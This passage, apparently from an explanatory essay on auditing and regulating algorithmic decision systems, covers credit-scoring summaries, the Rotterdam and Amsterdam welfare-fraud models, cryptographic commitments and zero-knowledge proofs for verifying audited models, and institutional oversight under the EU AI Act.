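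A ban works better when the lender and the regulator disagree about more facts than a summary can cover. Suppose the lender also wants the applicant's type of phone to count for 6 points, and the regulator wants it to count for 1. If the summary covers phones, the 4-point disagreement about moving remains, and the distance is 4², or 16. A simple model that uses only missed payments ignores both moving and phone type, and its distance is 2² + 1², or 5.

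In general, the regulator does better with a complex model and a summary if:

min E[(f − g − s)²] < min E[(g − s)²]

Here f is the lender's preferred model, g is the regulator's, and E is the average over all applicants. Each side is the smallest value that any simple formula s can achieve with the facts it may use. The left side is the part of the disagreement that a summary can't capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model can't capture. In the example with phones, the left side is 16 and the right side is 5, so the ban is better.

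Some conflicts don't call for a ban. A hospital and a software company may agree about the risk of every type of patient but care about different mixes of patients. In the theory, a sufficiently flexible model can predict risk accurately for every type, while a simple one has to be less accurate for some patients to be more accurate for others.

### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on the records of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model could use 518 variables, while the simple models and the summaries used five. The researchers chose variables that best explained repayment for the general summary, and variables, such as the average credit limit, that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority for the targeted one. Lenders approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent.

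| Model | Majority approval rate minus minority approval rate | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | About 0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 point | 0.114 |

Both summaries produced a smaller gap and more accurate predictions than either simple model. According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but in the results, 1.0 point is the gap that remains when the regulator chooses the simple model.

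The targeted summary's lead over the general one is smaller when measured by predicted repayment than by approval rates. The average predicted chance of repayment still differed between the two groups by 4.0 points with the targeted summary and 4.6 with the general one, compared with 10.1 with no rule. The near-zero gap in approvals therefore depends partly on where the lender sets the threshold. The researchers also had to infer people's race and ethnicity from names and addresses.

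The simple models used only five variables. Requiring a formula that small is much stricter than requiring an interpretable model, which could have, say, 15 inputs and curved relationships and might lose less accuracy. The results are a good argument against forcing lenders to use tiny formulas, but they are weaker evidence about interpretable models in general.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. The model's recession error was 0.178 with no rule, about 0.156 with either summary and 0.196 with the lender's simple model. The lender gave recessions a weight of 20 percent, which makes its average error about 0.131 with the targeted summary and 0.123 with its own simple model. The lender would therefore have preferred the simple model, so Blattner and colleagues' table doesn't fully support their conclusion that both sides preferred complex models with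 a summary.

A targeted summary also works only if the regulator suspects the right conflict. A summary designed to reveal racial disparities may show nothing about a lender that takes too many risks. And the theory assumes that the summary is not misleading. A builder can produce post-hoc explanations that make a harmful model look harmless, as Casper and colleagues note, so auditors need evidence that the builder does not control.

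Records of actual outcomes are harder to misrepresent than some other evidence, but they arrive late. Once a lender's customers have defaulted, it is too late for a regulator to prevent those loans, and she may not be able to tell whether the cause was a reckless model or bad luck. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish three stages at which a regulator can act: before the lender trains the model, before it uses the model, and afterwards. A rule can apply at one stage while the regulator checks compliance at another. For example, she might test the finished model to check whether the lender followed a rule against training on certain data.

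### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained information about the model through a request to the city and could run it on anonymised data about residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). This let them test how it would score people in different circumstances.

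Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that Rotterdam's software ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. A public description might have mentioned language skills as an input, but the journalists could show how the software used them. Rotterdam has since stopped using the system.

Amsterdam tried to avoid such faults from the start. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a system to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city chose an interpretable type of model with 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations.

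Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias. In a test in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

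The developers then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors and more weight to those in which Western applicants had. After this, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, and Lighthouse Reports confirmed the result.

The journalists had unusually good access. The city released all the code and documents they requested in 2023. Privacy law barred the city from sharing data on how the model had scored real applicants, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. This gave the journalists some of the benefit of having the data without exposing anyone's file, but they had to trust officials to run the tests as written.

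The city then piloted the model on real applications, where it was again biased and no better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. Amsterdam dropped the project. Lighthouse Reports dates that decision to autumn 2024, but the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives an end date of September 2023, which may refer to the pilot.

Openness let outsiders confirm the bias and the repair, but only the pilot could show them and the city how the model would perform on new applicants. Old investigations couldn't show this because a model can treat groups equally in the data it learned from and still treat them unequally in the next year's applications.

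The city's definition of fairness also set no limit on the number of wrongful investigations, only requiring that they be spread evenly between groups. Suppose, with invented error rates, that 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud and the model flags 20 of them, along with 5 percent of everyone else. It would wrongly flag about 49 people, more than twice as many as it catches, and would still pass the city's test if the 5 percent rate were the same for every group.

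A council of 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates, raised this objection in 2022. The council argued that the system affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Supporters could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, and that catching these early protects people from repaying money later. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Better bias tests can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the city should score applicants for suspicion at all.

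### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

A bank can show an auditor one model and run another. It may have updated its software since the audit or prepared a fairer version for the auditor. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed two cryptographic tools for this problem.

One is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same one. The bank publishes:

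c = H(w, r)

Here H is the hash function, w is the model's weights, and r is a long random number that the bank keeps secret. Without r, a competitor could guess likely formulas and hash each one until the result matched c. The bank later gives w and r to the auditor in confidence. She recomputes c, confirms that it matches the published string and tests the model. The bank can't replace the model afterwards without publishing a new commitment.

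The commitment does not show that this model made a particular decision, but an auditor who is allowed to see the model can check by rerunning a random sample of decisions. If the bank used a different model for 1 percent of its decisions and this changed the results, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one of them. For this check to work, the bank must record its decisions before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

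An applicant isn't allowed to see the model, so she needs the other tool, a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Take the earlier applicant with an income of £40,000 and one missed payment, who scored 50. The bank would prove that it knows a weight w₁ for each £1,000 of income, a weight w₂ for each missed payment and a random number r for which:

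H(w₁, w₂, r) = c, and 40w₁ + w₂ = 50

To do this, the bank's software writes the calculation as a set of equations and commits to all the values in them, which it disguises with random numbers. The applicant's software then tests the equations at random points. If the bank had used other weights, the test would almost certainly fail. If the test passes, the applicant knows that the committed formula produced her score, but she doesn't learn the formula from the proof.

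The proof can't hide what people can infer from the scores. If a second applicant with £30,000 and no missed payments learns that she scored 60, she can work out that w₁ is 2. She and the first applicant can then work out together that w₂ is −30. A model with millions of weights is much harder to reconstruct, though someone who queries it many times can still learn something about it.

Producing a proof takes far more computing than making the decision it checks. For a short formula, this hardly matters. But zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a company could prove a sample of disputed decisions but not every reply from a popular chatbot. Newer methods may be faster.

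These tools can prove that a particular model produced a result from a particular input, but not that the model is fair or the input accurate. If the applicant's file contains someone else's missed payment, the proof will still confirm that the model calculated her score from that file. But it would stop the kind of cheating that Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which the developer reports the answer to a different input. A similar proof could have shown the journalists in Amsterdam that officials had run the tests as written, provided the city had committed to the data beforehand.

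### Powers to act on what an audit finds

Many governments rely on an official to review each output before it takes effect. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies, 20 of which restrict fully automated decisions. It found that most research suggests people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. The policies can therefore make a faulty system look safe and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to junior staff.

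The experiments described earlier mostly support Green. Clinicians, for example, became less accurate when they received advice from a biased model. Individual review still has some value, especially when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. In Australia, people complained about the aged-care tool partly because assessors could not overrule it. Green doesn't want to abolish such reviews, but he would require agencies to show that the reviews work.

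He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the system, with evidence that any human review will be effective. It would then publish this justification, and it couldn't use the system until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

Green's scheme would have given benefit recipients' objections more force in Amsterdam. The city consulted them and changed the model in response, for instance by removing age, but it could still go ahead when they opposed the whole project. The scheme would face a practical difficulty, because the decisive evidence against Smart Check came from using it on real applicants. An agency may need approval for a small trial, and then separate approval for wider use once the results are in.

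Private developers need a different kind of oversight because no public body approves their models in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI did not require a report after the Hugging Face incident, because the law covers only narrowly defined critical safety incidents.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide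 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

The researchers who investigated OpenAI had no such powers and had to accept the company's terms. Even with these powers, the Commission needs people who can design the tests and understand the results. Talbert writes in The Regulatory Review that access is only as effective as regulators' ability to interpret what they receive.

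Laws such as Illinois' can also make companies hire outside auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, so it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies be unable to shop around for a favourable auditor, and that a separate body be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its system. If the company had to publish a new commitment with every change to the model, outsiders could at least see that the audit no longer covers the version in use.
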